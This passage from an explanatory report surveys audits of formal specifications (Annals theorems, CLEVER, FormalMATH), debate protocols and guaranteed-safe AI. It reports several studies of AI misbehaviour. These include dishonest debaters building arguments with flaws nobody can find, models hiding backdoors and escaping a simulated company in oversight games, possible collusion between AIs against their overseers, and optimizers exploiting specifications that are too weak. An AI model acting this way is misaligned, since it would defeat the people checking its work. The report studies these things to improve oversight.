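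The alternative is to anticipate the conditions. Thompson planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit would score well only if it worked on all of them. He acknowledged that no experiment could cover every combination. Testing ten chips at five temperatures and five voltages takes 250 combinations, and testing each with the soldering iron both plugged in and unplugged would double that to 500.

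Krenn and colleagues were better placed to catch their omission of thermal noise, because detector physicists already keep a list of important noise sources that includes it. Few fields have such a list, and a safety proposal that relies on a model of the whole world would need a far longer one.

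## How often audited formal statements are still wrong

Reading a statement instead of a solution saves a lot of work, but it protects people only if they read the statement correctly. The Yang–Mills committee caught a theorem that was too weak, but one success doesn't show how often careful readers miss such errors. In 2026 several groups gathered evidence on this by auditing formal statements that people had already written and, in some cases, reviewed.

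### Fifty theorems from the *Annals*

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 theorem statements in Lean by hand over ten months for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Each is the main result of a paper the journal has published since 2020. The team, mostly from Imperial College London, included mathematicians from several fields who had used Lean before. They reviewed each finished statement in depth for mishandled edge cases, missing assumptions and discrepancies with the paper.

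They then gave every file to Claude Fable 5, to GPT-5.6 Sol, and to Claude again. The instructions were to look for subtle errors in the statement and in the definitions it relies on. The audits sorted the 50 statements as follows:

- 32 had no mathematically significant problem.
- 11 contained a mistake in the formalization.
- 7 came from papers that had left out an assumption, which made the published theorem false as printed.

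Experts had written, reviewed and passed the statements, but 22% were mistranslations. Another seven were presumably faithful translations of false sentences, and someone relying on the formal version would have been no better off. Counting both, 36% needed a correction.

Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. One theorem puts an upper limit on a probability using the logarithm of a size ℓ, which the paper allows to be 1. When ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the limit fails, because the probability is always above 0. Specialists wouldn't be misled, because they know the theorem is about larger values of ℓ, but a Lean statement has to include that assumption explicitly.

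Browning and colleagues were surprised by how much authors in some fields leave unsaid. Authors may assume that a function is measurable (roughly, regular enough to integrate) without saying so, or write "solution" without specifying which of several definitions of a solution to an equation they mean. The team sometimes had to ask them. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) reports similar gaps in standard textbooks, found while formalizing part of the theory of machine learning.

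The 22% figure is probably too low for research mathematics in general. The team rated all 207 papers in the period by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean, and started with the easiest. Of the 50 papers they finished, 36 needed only definitions already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and none came from the two hardest of the five levels. A statement that needs new definitions has more parts that could be wrong. The team was also reviewing its own work, and an outsider might have caught more errors.

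The team corrected everything the AI audits found before releasing the statements, and nobody has reported another mistake since. By 2 October, other groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. Those 40 are therefore true, but some could still be weaker than intended.

### What 511 corrections show

Google DeepMind maintains FormalConjectures, a collection of formal statements, mostly of open problems. Browning and colleagues report that on 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 statements and had accepted 511 corrections of misformalizations. The ratio of corrections to statements is 14%, but this is not an error rate.

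The 511 corrections fixed past mistakes, so the current error rate depends on how many faulty statements nobody has found. If 200 remain, the rate is about 6%, and if 1,000 remain, it is about 28%. Both are compatible with 511 past corrections. One correction may also repair several statements, or one statement may need several corrections. A large number of corrections can even be a good sign, since it may mean that people are checking carefully. Estimating the current rate would require a thorough audit of a random sample of perhaps a hundred statements.

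The corrections show that faulty statements often got into the collection. This is partly because of the sources, since many of the problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left assumptions out of his wording. Ralf Stephan writes in Asher's *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), a discussion among Lean users, that "there is not only AI slop but also Erdös slop".

The same discussion contains a case in which people preferred to read the solutions rather than formalize them. Aletheia, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, had produced candidate solutions to many Erdős problems. Experts graded them by hand and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Kevin Barreto says that he pushed for automatic formalization instead but was turned down because of the effort needed to check the statements. Another obstacle was that Lean's library lacked much of the mathematics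 the solutions used. Still, auditing a separate statement for every problem can take so much work that reading ordinary proofs seems preferable.

### Specifications for small programs

Formal statements can be wrong for simple programs as well as for difficult theorems like those in the *Annals*. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a test of whether AI can write programs and prove them correct in Lean. CLEVER has 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written specification. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings one by one and accepted all of them.

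Sosso and colleagues had an AI agent read the English description of each problem, write its own specification without seeing the original, and try to prove the two equivalent. If the specifications differed, the agent had to argue which one was wrong, ideally with a counterexample, or explain why both were reasonable readings. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 each did this for every problem.

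The errors fall into these types. Five specifications have errors of two types, so the numbers add up to 85.

| Type of error | Specifications | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | It asks for the smallest prime instead of the largest |
| "And" where "if" belongs | 15 | No program can satisfy it when one input is zero |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | A program meant to swap upper and lower case may return its input unchanged |
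| Missing requirement | 8 | The digits of a binary number need not be 0 or 1 |
| Rule that covers invalid cases | 7 | It compares a path with others of the wrong length |
| Missing edge case | 4 | Any answer will do for an empty string |
| Rounded or cut-off arithmetic | 4 | A negative score becomes zero |
| Reading past the end of a list | 4 | An empty string appears to begin with the letter A |
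| Other | 10 | The permitted error is too small for answers rounded to two decimals |

The second type is easy to overlook. Suppose a program should compute the remainder after dividing by p, which only makes sense if p is positive. A correct specification reads "if p > 0, then the result is the remainder". A faulty one reads "p > 0 and the result is the remainder". When p is 0, the faulty version is false whatever the program returns, so no program can meet it. Both versions contain the same two conditions, so a reader who checks that nothing is missing will approve either.

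Of the 80 specifications, 48 contain mistakes in how the author expressed the idea in Lean, though the author probably knew what the program should do. The other 32 have errors only in their meaning.

Lighter checks had found far fewer faults. Sosso and colleagues mention one earlier group whose automated tests flagged 18 of the specifications, and another whose tests found counterexamples for 10 problems. A low count from a quick audit is therefore weak evidence that few errors exist. The list of 80 faulty specifications may also be incomplete, because different models can miss the same errors. Still, GPT-5.4 largely agreed with the final annotation, which came from Claude's runs. It flagged 76 of the 81 problems marked as faulty (80 with faulty specifications and one with a broken helper function) and 8 of the 80 problems marked as sound.

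A further 13 specifications were sound but captured only one of several reasonable readings of the English description. In one problem, the program must return a root of a polynomial as a fraction, but some polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have a real root that can't be written as a fraction. The original specification accepts an approximate root, although the description never mentions approximation, while the agents' versions required an exact one. An auditor can't call either reading a mistake without asking the person who wrote the description.

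### A minus sign that stops at zero

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting one from another has to produce a natural number, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from FormalMATH, a large set of math problems. It defines two sets, where a and b can be any positive whole number:

- M contains every number of the form a² + 1.
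- N contains every number of the form b² − 4b + 5.

The claim is that N contains everything in M and something more. In ordinary arithmetic this is true, because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1. M is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and N has all of those as well as 1. But the formal version declares b to be a natural number, so b² − 4b can't go below zero:

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same formula in the Lean statement |
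| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

N no longer contains 1 or 2, so it is 5, 10, 17 and so on. M contains everything in N and something more, which is the reverse of the claim. The Lean formula matches the textbook symbol for symbol, and declaring b as an integer would fix the error. To notice the problem, a reader has to know Lean's subtraction rule and remember to check what kind of numbers are involved at every minus sign.

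This fault made the formal statement of a true theorem false, so nobody can prove it. In a program's specification, the same rule can cause an error that is harder to notice. One of the CLEVER specifications ranks names by a score that can be negative. Because Lean turns every negative score into 0, the specification treats −1 and −10 as equal. Similarly, Lean returns 0 for division by zero and for the square root of a negative number.

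Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such traps. For example, it looks for every subtraction of natural numbers and tries to prove that the result can't fall below zero. If it can't prove this, it issues a warning. They ran the program on 13 versions of five collections of math problems, about 10,000 statements in all, and got 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, they had a machine-checkable demonstration that the statement was unprovable or empty.

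Neither figure is an error rate. Many of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of one another, so the same fault can appear several times. ProverBench alone accounts for 208 of the 398, and 199 of its findings come from using axioms where a statement needed a proof. Many of the ordinary warnings are false alarms, and an AI filter dismissed 35% of the ordinary warnings for ProverBench.

The checkers also can't determine whether a formal statement matches its English original, so the researchers tested whether language models could, using 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its objections were correct, so a person would have to read about four objections to find one real error. GPT-5.4 did much better on CLEVER, but the problems were different and it could test its objections in Lean.

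### How faults come to light

People often discover that a formal statement is faulty only when somebody tries to prove it, and a surprisingly easy proof is an early clue. Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved the formal version of Erdős's problem 124 by using a weakness in its wording. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the proof was trivial and that nobody had noticed the misformalization until then.

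This clue weakens when provers are strong and their proofs are long. If a weak prover solves a famous problem, we have good reason to suspect the formal statement, because the prover couldn't have solved the real problem. A strong prover might have solved either the real problem or a flawed version of it. A long proof doesn't show that the statement is right, because a prover can take a laborious route to an easy theorem, and nobody reading a million lines would recognize that a page would have been enough. The Yang–Mills theorem, for example, was too weak despite its enormous proof.

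The CLEVER audit includes a small test of whether agents satisfy a faulty specification more often when the fault makes it too weak. Agents also had to write programs and prove that they met the original specifications. At this stage Claude objected to 44 of the 81 faulty problems, but for 34 it produced a program with a valid proof and raised no objection. Sosso and colleagues identified 17 faults of types that usually make a specification too weak. Claude satisfied 13 of those 17 specifications, compared with 21 of the other 64, and GPT-5.4's results were nearly the same. This pattern is expected, since a weaker specification is easier to meet, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory because they inferred from each fault's type whether it weakened the specification.

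Repeated failure to find a proof is another clue that a statement is faulty, and it becomes more useful as provers improve. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements they knew to be faulty. Two older provers had solved none of the originals, but they solved only three and two of the corrected versions. When provers fail that often on sound statements, another failure is weak evidence of a fault. In the CLEVER audit, by contrast, GPT-5.4 solved 72 of the 78 problems that were sound and feasible.

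A failed proof attempt is stronger evidence of a faulty statement when the prover is stronger. Suppose that one statement in ten is impossible to prove. If a prover that solves 15% of sound statements fails on one, the chance that the statement is at fault rises only from 10% to about 12%. If the prover solves 92% of sound statements, the chance rises to about 58%. Failure doesn't help identify faults in famous open problems, where everyone expects it. It can even mislead by making a statement look faulty when it is only very hard to prove. For example, one CLEVER problem asks for a program about Collatz sequences, and proving that any program meets its specification would require proving the Collatz conjecture.

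A stronger prover also makes counterexamples easier to find, and they take little effort to review. Anyone can confirm by hand that 2 belongs to M and not to the faulty version of N. But an ordinary counterexample shows that a statement is false, so it can't expose a theorem that is true but too weak. To expose a weak specification, someone has to find a bad solution that meets it, such as the program that returns its input unchanged. Surprise at a result can also help people find errors. Openwall (2026) reports that somebody traced the purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture to the bug in Lean's kernel within three days.

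Strong provers therefore make it easier to find statements that are false and harder to notice those that are too weak. An auditor can compensate by deliberately looking for weakness. In the *Annals* audit, the models were told not to attempt the real proofs, but were invited to look for a much simpler proof or a disproof, which would suggest a misformalization. Comparing two independently written specifications, as in the CLEVER audit, also works when both are easy to satisfy. Of the 81 faulty problems, Claude flagged 79 by comparing specifications in its two main runs, against 44 when it tried to write correct programs. The same two runs produced the final annotation, so the count of 79 somewhat overstates how well the method works. GPT-5.4, whose runs did not contribute to the annotation, flagged 72 by comparing specifications and 41 by trying to write programs.

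### Which definitions to read

An auditor also has to find the definitions that affect what a theorem means. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that maps how the definitions and results in a project depend on one another. Its Lean Compass feature picks out the parts that an auditor has to read.

It starts from the theorem and follows references according to two rules:

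- For a theorem, follow everything in the statement and ignore the proof.
- For a definition, follow everything, including the body.

It repeats this for each new item until it finds nothing more, then adds any axioms in the project. The rules for proofs and definitions differ because the kernel has already checked the proofs, and replacing a proof wouldn't change the meaning of its theorem. Changing the body of a definition can change the meaning of every statement that uses it.

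Suppose a theorem states that every "tidy" number is even. The definition of "tidy" uses the sum of a number's digits, and the proof uses forty lemmas about remainders. The auditor has to read the theorem's statement, the definition of "tidy" and the definition of a digit sum, but can skip all forty lemmas. If a lemma and the definition of "tidy" both rely on another definition, the auditor still has to read that definition.

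The savings depend on how much of the project is proof. Yanahama and Sannai tested six projects, and these are four of their results:

| Theorem | Project items it depends on | Items to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carleson's theorem, on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| A construction of Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem, from quantum physics | 196 | 94 |
| A lemma about a digital signature scheme | 33 | 22 |

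The average reduction was between 94% and 99% in the three projects that consist mostly of proofs, 69% in the physics library, and 27% in the signature project, which is mostly definitions. So the tool helps least when people formalize something new and have to write the definitions as they go.

A shorter list is less likely to contain a mistake that reviewers miss. Suppose that one item in fifty contains a fault that its reader misses, and that these faults are independent. The chance of at least one such fault is about 10% with 5 items, about 25% with 14, and about 85% with 94. The real chances depend on how complicated each item is, and Yanahama and Sannai counted items but did not measure how long people take to read them.

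Lean Compass also leaves out Mathlib and Lean's standard library, which it assumes are correct. That is reasonable, since many people use those definitions and would probably notice a mistake. But a correct definition can still surprise a reader. Lean's subtraction works as its developers intended, so Lean Compass would never list it for review, and the auditor of the FormalMATH problem would see only a familiar minus sign.

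### A crash outside the theorem

Lean Compass works outward from a theorem, so it can't reveal code that no theorem covers. A test of lean-zip, Claude's Lean version of the zlib compression library, found a fault in such code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how the blog's author gave the code to Claude in April 2026 and asked it to look for faults. He first removed all the theorems and documentation, because a model that knew the code was verified might have given up early.

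Claude ran 16 fuzzing programs for about 19 hours and made more than 105 million attempts to break the library. It found no memory faults in the library's own compiled code, which is a very good result for this kind of software, but it found two problems elsewhere.

The first bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. An archive records the size of each compressed file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive that listed a size of several billion gigabytes could crash the program. The library's main theorem, that decompression undoes compression, couldn't have ruled this out, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send anything.

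The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. Computers usually hold these numbers in 64 bits, and a sum that is too large starts again from zero. When n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may then write far more than that. The proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works. A developer had proposed a fix by the time the post appeared.

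An auditor who read the main theorem would have found nothing wrong with it. To find the first problem, they would have had to list everything the library does and check which parts the theorem leaves out. Slides from Lean in June 2026 still summarize the project by saying that the AI "proved the code correct". They show an improved theorem that lets the user choose the size limit, which was previously fixed at one gigabyte. The summary is fair for the compressor and decompressor that the theorem names, but anyone who opens a ZIP archive with lean-zip also runs the code that reads the archive, which the theorem does not cover.

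## Must checking fall behind finding? Arguments and a cost model

The cases so far show that review sometimes gets harder, but they don't show whether it has to. AI safety researchers have argued about this for years, usually by asking whether verifying a solution is easier than generating one. If it is, people can give work to an optimizer far more capable than they are and still catch its mistakes.

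### Problems with short certificates

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the standard example of an answer that is easier to check than to find. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, mentions Sudoku and, more loosely, a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build although any visitor can quickly see whether it works.

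The two primes are a certificate, a piece of information that makes a claim quick to check. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are far harder to solve than to check. A stronger optimizer finds more answers to such a problem, and each takes no more work to check than before.

A "no" answer may have no short proof. A list assigning each number to a group would have been enough to prove that the Pythagorean triples formula had a solution, but the proof that it has none took up almost 200 terabytes.

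### Questioning a stronger prover

An interactive proof replaces a long certificate with a series of questions. Suppose a powerful program, the prover, claims that two diagrams, each with thousands of numbered points joined by lines, show different networks rather than the same network with its points renumbered. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every such claim, but the verifier can secretly pick one diagram, renumber its points at random and ask the prover which one it was. A strong enough prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

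Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier with limited time can check the answer to any problem in a much larger class, PSPACE, by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with limited memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time.

Those methods need a precisely stated problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar method for ordinary questions. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and then a person judges which agent gave the most true and useful information.

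*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could work for a large pull request. One agent writes the code, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes the step where the function calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version is different. The judge only has to look up which version is installed. If each exchange halves the part in dispute, 20 exchanges are enough to reduce a million steps to one.

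### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that people think checking is easier than finding because they draw on NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. That is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

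Commenters reply that a customer can refuse work that is hard to check. One compares the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, so the customer can ask for a taller one. Another says people use "verification" both for deciding whether a program computes a given function, which no general method can do, and for checking a proof that it does, which a machine can do easily. But a customer who refuses unclear work will reject some correct work, and the best solution may have no clear version.

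The discussion also covers attackers, who can concentrate on hiding one flaw while a reviewer has to search the whole program. But once someone points out a flaw, confirming it is usually easy. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a model can point out possible bugs and a person can judge whether each one is real. One commenter on Wentworth's post looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone had explained them.

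This is a good reason to use AI reviewers, but it applies only to flaws that somebody finds. An input that makes a program fail is a short proof that the program has a bug, but there is usually no equally short proof that a program has no bugs. Fixing every reported bug doesn't prove that none remain.

### Plans with effects nobody can foresee

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky is more concerned about plans than programs. A plan's effects depend on the real world, which people understand only partly, and a much smarter system would know things about it that they don't. He argues that if people can work out all of a plan's effects before it is carried out, the system that made it must be much weaker than they are in that field. He compares the reviewer to someone in the thirteenth century who could study an air conditioner's design correctly and still not know why the air comes out cold,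 because they don't know the physics.

Paul Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thinks experience in research and development shows that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field.

The air conditioner example partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. A medieval buyer could feel that it worked without understanding it, just as engineers can measure a chip whose layout makes no sense to them. But even people who understood refrigeration used ozone-damaging chemicals for more than 40 years before chemists warned of the danger in 1974. Christiano's argument is most convincing when people can try a solution on a small scale and see the effects soon, while Yudkowsky's is strongest when harm appears late or far away, or when a first failure would be too serious to allow another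 attempt.

Yudkowsky also doubts that one advanced AI can safely check another, because the two might cooperate against the people who rely on them. This objection applies directly to debate, which depends on the agents remaining opponents.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as judges and debaters, partly on physics questions. They improved the rules to stop several kinds of cheating, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake.

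They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test proves that it has prime factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits the claim into two parts, that there are no prime factors below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, but they found versions that were harder to recognize for every physics question they were studying.

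To build such an argument, the debater repeatedly picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. After enough of these, the argument probably contains a false claim, but the debater doesn't know which one. An honest argument can look just as long and complicated. If exactly one of an argument's 10,000 steps is wrong and the judge checks 100 at random, the judge has a 1% chance of finding the error.

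Theorists had shown that debate could settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters had unlimited computing power, and even more with an extra rule. Barnes and Christiano argue that for realistic debaters, the guarantee shrinks to MA, the class of problems whose answers have a short proof that a verifier can check with the help of random choices. This is close to the short certificates with which the argument began. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may also have a short reason of its own for an answer while the version a person could judge is far too long to write out.

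### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to reduce this problem. The prover, Alice, divides her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains or loses according to how far off he was. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges only the last step.

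Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, and the judge decides whether the subclaim is true. Nine times out of ten it is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can therefore reject the conclusion without finding the flaw.

But Bob could express the same doubts when all ten subclaims are true. If the argument needs all ten, a 10% doubt about each can add up to certainty that one is false, and Alice's good argument fails. To limit this, the stakes rise in every round, and Alice's argument has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. For an argument that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10.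 If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, ρ is 4 for the claim that most did, however many studies there are, because critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favorable ones to change the conclusion.

Debate saves work over checking the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. It therefore suits questions that depend on the weight of evidence better than proofs in which every step matters. A proof checker can often handle such proofs instead. Code falls in between, since many overlapping tests can support the same conclusion.

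An honest Alice may lose if she has no stable argument, so the method rejects some correct answers, but it still gives Bob a way to beat false ones. The theorem is about what good strategies can achieve, and real training might not find them. It also assumes that the person judges the last step correctly. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the main theorem, which had defined stability using the wrong kind of probability.

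### What happens as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below their opponent should win about one game in eleven.

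The researchers gave each model a general rating and separate ratings for attack and defense in each game. They also modeled nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these chances that the whole chain succeeds:

| Game | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Debate, with the overseer as judge | 51.7% |
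| Mafia, finding a secret traitor among the players | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fall further for stronger systems. Adding intermediate overseers doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. In a game that favors neither side and where ability counts equally for both, a single check across a 400-point gap in ability succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps lowers the chance of success to 6%, because both checks must succeed. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, the same split raises the chance from 50% to 58%. It therefore helps to design tasks that favor the overseer.

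In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters gained almost nothing from it. In the backdoor game, stronger attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. This counts against the idea that stronger optimizers always hide faults better. Even the best attackers won only about half their games against the weakest defenders, so the 10% figure appears to depend on extrapolating beyond the games played. The backdoors were also often obvious to people, and the overseers were all models, so the results don't show how well human overseers would do.

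Some tasks reach a point where more ability stops helping. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence might not beat a person at something that simple. Similarly, no amount of intelligence can get an invalid proof past a proof checker unless the checker has a bug.

### Meeting a condition and getting what you wanted

The complexity results concern whether a solution meets a stated condition. In the notation of the sorting example, they help establish that a solution x is in S, the set of solutions that meet the specification. They can't show that S matches W, the set of solutions the specification's author would accept.

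In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth uses the example of buying a refrigerator to make this point. He wants the best one by his own long-term values, but he couldn't write down a condition that picks it out. If an AI gave him a proof that a certain fridge was best, he still couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. He believes that most of the goods in his house are worse than they could be in ways he hasn't noticed, and that companies don't fix such faults because buyers don't know to look for them. A commenter replies that buyers don't need the best possible product, and that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever ideas.

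Wentworth also says that writing a formal specification of a program takes at least as much work as writing the program. This can be true even if Kleppmann is right that a specification is far easier to write than a proof, since proofs can be many times longer than the code.

Debate can use a person's judgments about what they want in place of a formal specification. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the right answer partly by those judgments, so if the person overlooks something that matters to them, winning the debate honestly doesn't correct the oversight.

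An AI opponent could still help audit a specification by searching for bad solutions that meet it. Each one is a short certificate that the specification is too weak, provided the auditor recognizes the solution as bad. Again, there is no equally simple certificate that every solution that meets the specification is acceptable.

### Counting the hours

A simple model compares the expert time that the two kinds of review take. With n solutions at r hours each,

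cost of output review = n × r.

With m specifications at a hours each, which auditors have to check again k times after someone finds gaps in them,

cost of specification audit = m × a × (1 + k).

An audit saves time mainly when specifications are shorter than solutions or when one specification covers many solutions. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) expects both in software. It proposes that people judge the decisions and contracts that code must follow, which it describes as short, stable and far fewer than code changes. It labels this an opinion.

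The counts in this example come from OpenAI's October release, but the hours are assumptions. Reading 722 manuscripts at 40 hours each would take 28,880 hours. If each of the 372 problems or groups had one formal statement, auditing each statement once at 5 hours would take 1,860 hours, about 6% as much. The next table varies a and k.

| Assumed hours per audit | No re-audit | One re-audit | Three re-audits |
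| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1,860 | 3,720 | 7,440 |
| 20 | 7,440 | 14,880 | 29,760 |
| 40 | 14,880 | 29,760 | 59,520 |
| 80 | 29,760 | 59,520 | 119,040 |

The advantage disappears once a × (1 + k) reaches about 78 hours per statement. That would take about 15 re-audits at 5 hours per audit, but only one at 40 hours.

The example overstates the savings from specification audit because it assumes that every result has a machine-checked proof. Only about 42% of the main results had one, so people would still have to read roughly 420 manuscripts, which would take 16,800 hours. Adding all 1,860 hours of auditing brings the total to about 18,700 hours, a saving of 35% instead of 94%. The model also leaves out the work of writing the formal statements. On the other hand, it counts every re-audit as a full audit, when an auditor may only need to check a small change and its effects.

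A stronger optimizer can affect both costs. It raises n if solutions become easier to produce, and r if they become harder to read. It can also raise k by finding gaps that weaker optimizers missed. Specification audit keeps its advantage if those gaps run out after a few corrections, but may lose it if each correction reveals another gap.

### Holding the chance of a miss fixed

Hours alone are misleading, because anyone can save time by checking less carefully. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates the oversight a project needs from the oversight it gets, and notes that organizations may skip oversight to save money. An organization that skips every re-audit has k = 0 and looks efficient in the table, even if its specifications are full of gaps.

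A fair comparison has to give both methods the same chance of missing a fault. Assume a 40-hour reading of a manuscript misses 3% of the faults that matter and a 5-hour audit of a statement misses 40%. If auditors miss faults independently, the chance that four of them all miss the same fault is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Each statement then needs 20 hours instead of 5, and the total with no re-audit rises from 1,860 hours to 7,440. Specification audit still takes fewer hours, but three re-audits would now erase its advantage.

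This matters a lot if faults are common. If 22% of the 372 statements were wrong, the rate in the *Annals* dataset, about 82 would be faulty. A single 5-hour audit of each statement would miss about 33 of these, while four independent audits of each would miss about two in total.

Auditors who share a blind spot don't miss faults independently. If none of them knows that Lean's natural-number subtraction stops at zero, adding a fifth or sixth auditor who doesn't know it either won't catch the faults it causes. If one fault in ten is invisible to everyone available, the chance of missing a fault stays at 10% or more however many hours they spend, so they can't reach the 3% that the comparison requires. They would need a different kind of check, such as the comparison of specifications in the CLEVER audit.

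A missed fault in a specification can also do more harm than one in a single program, even if a reviewer is equally likely to miss either. If the specification covers 10,000 programs, a gap in it can affect all of them, while a fault missed in one program lets only that program through. A strong optimizer makes widespread harm more likely, because once it finds an easy way to exploit the gap, it can do so every time.

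## Guaranteed-safe AI: auditing the specification instead of the output

Guaranteed-safe AI would extend Flyspeck's division of labor from theorems to systems that act in the world. An AI produces an output that nobody can follow, a machine checks a proof about it, and people read only the statement it proves. Under the cost model, this saves work if one statement covers many outputs and auditors rarely have to review it again. Both conditions are harder to meet when the statement must define which effects on the world are acceptable.

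### Three parts and a proof

The name comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their design, the AI doesn't act on the world directly. Each output first has to get past three components:

- **The world model** describes mathematically what could happen if people use the output.
- **The safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- **The verifier** produces a guarantee that the output meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally this is a proof certificate that anyone can check by machine.

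A specification for sorting needs no world model, because the returned list itself shows whether it is in order. Whether a new drug or a switching command hurts somebody depends on what happens afterwards, so a safety specification for either one does need a world model.

Let M(x) be every course of events that the world model allows after output x, and let A be the set of outcomes that the specification accepts. In the simplest case, the verifier proves that

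M(x) ⊆ A,

or that everything the model allows is acceptable. Two further things have to be true before anyone is safe. What really happens must be among the events in M(x), and A must contain nothing that people would reject. No proof can establish either of these, so people have to judge them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. They want the world model to handle uncertainty even when nobody knows the odds. For example, a model might assign a 10% probability to a storm but no probabilities to the things a particular driver might do.

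### What people audit at each level

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. This is their scale for world models, with the part that people would have to judge:

| Level | World model | What people audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Nothing |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Nothing inside it |
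| 2 | A machine-learned generator of cause-and-effect models | Whether it gives enough weight to models that people made |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models, possibly machine-made | The whole model, by experts in the field |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | No audit named, though people must still accept the laws and the data |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Only the specification |

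The scale for safety specifications has eight levels:

| Level | Safety specification | What people audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | The system itself |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | The words, but not the interpretation |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for a few manageable properties | People write the rules |
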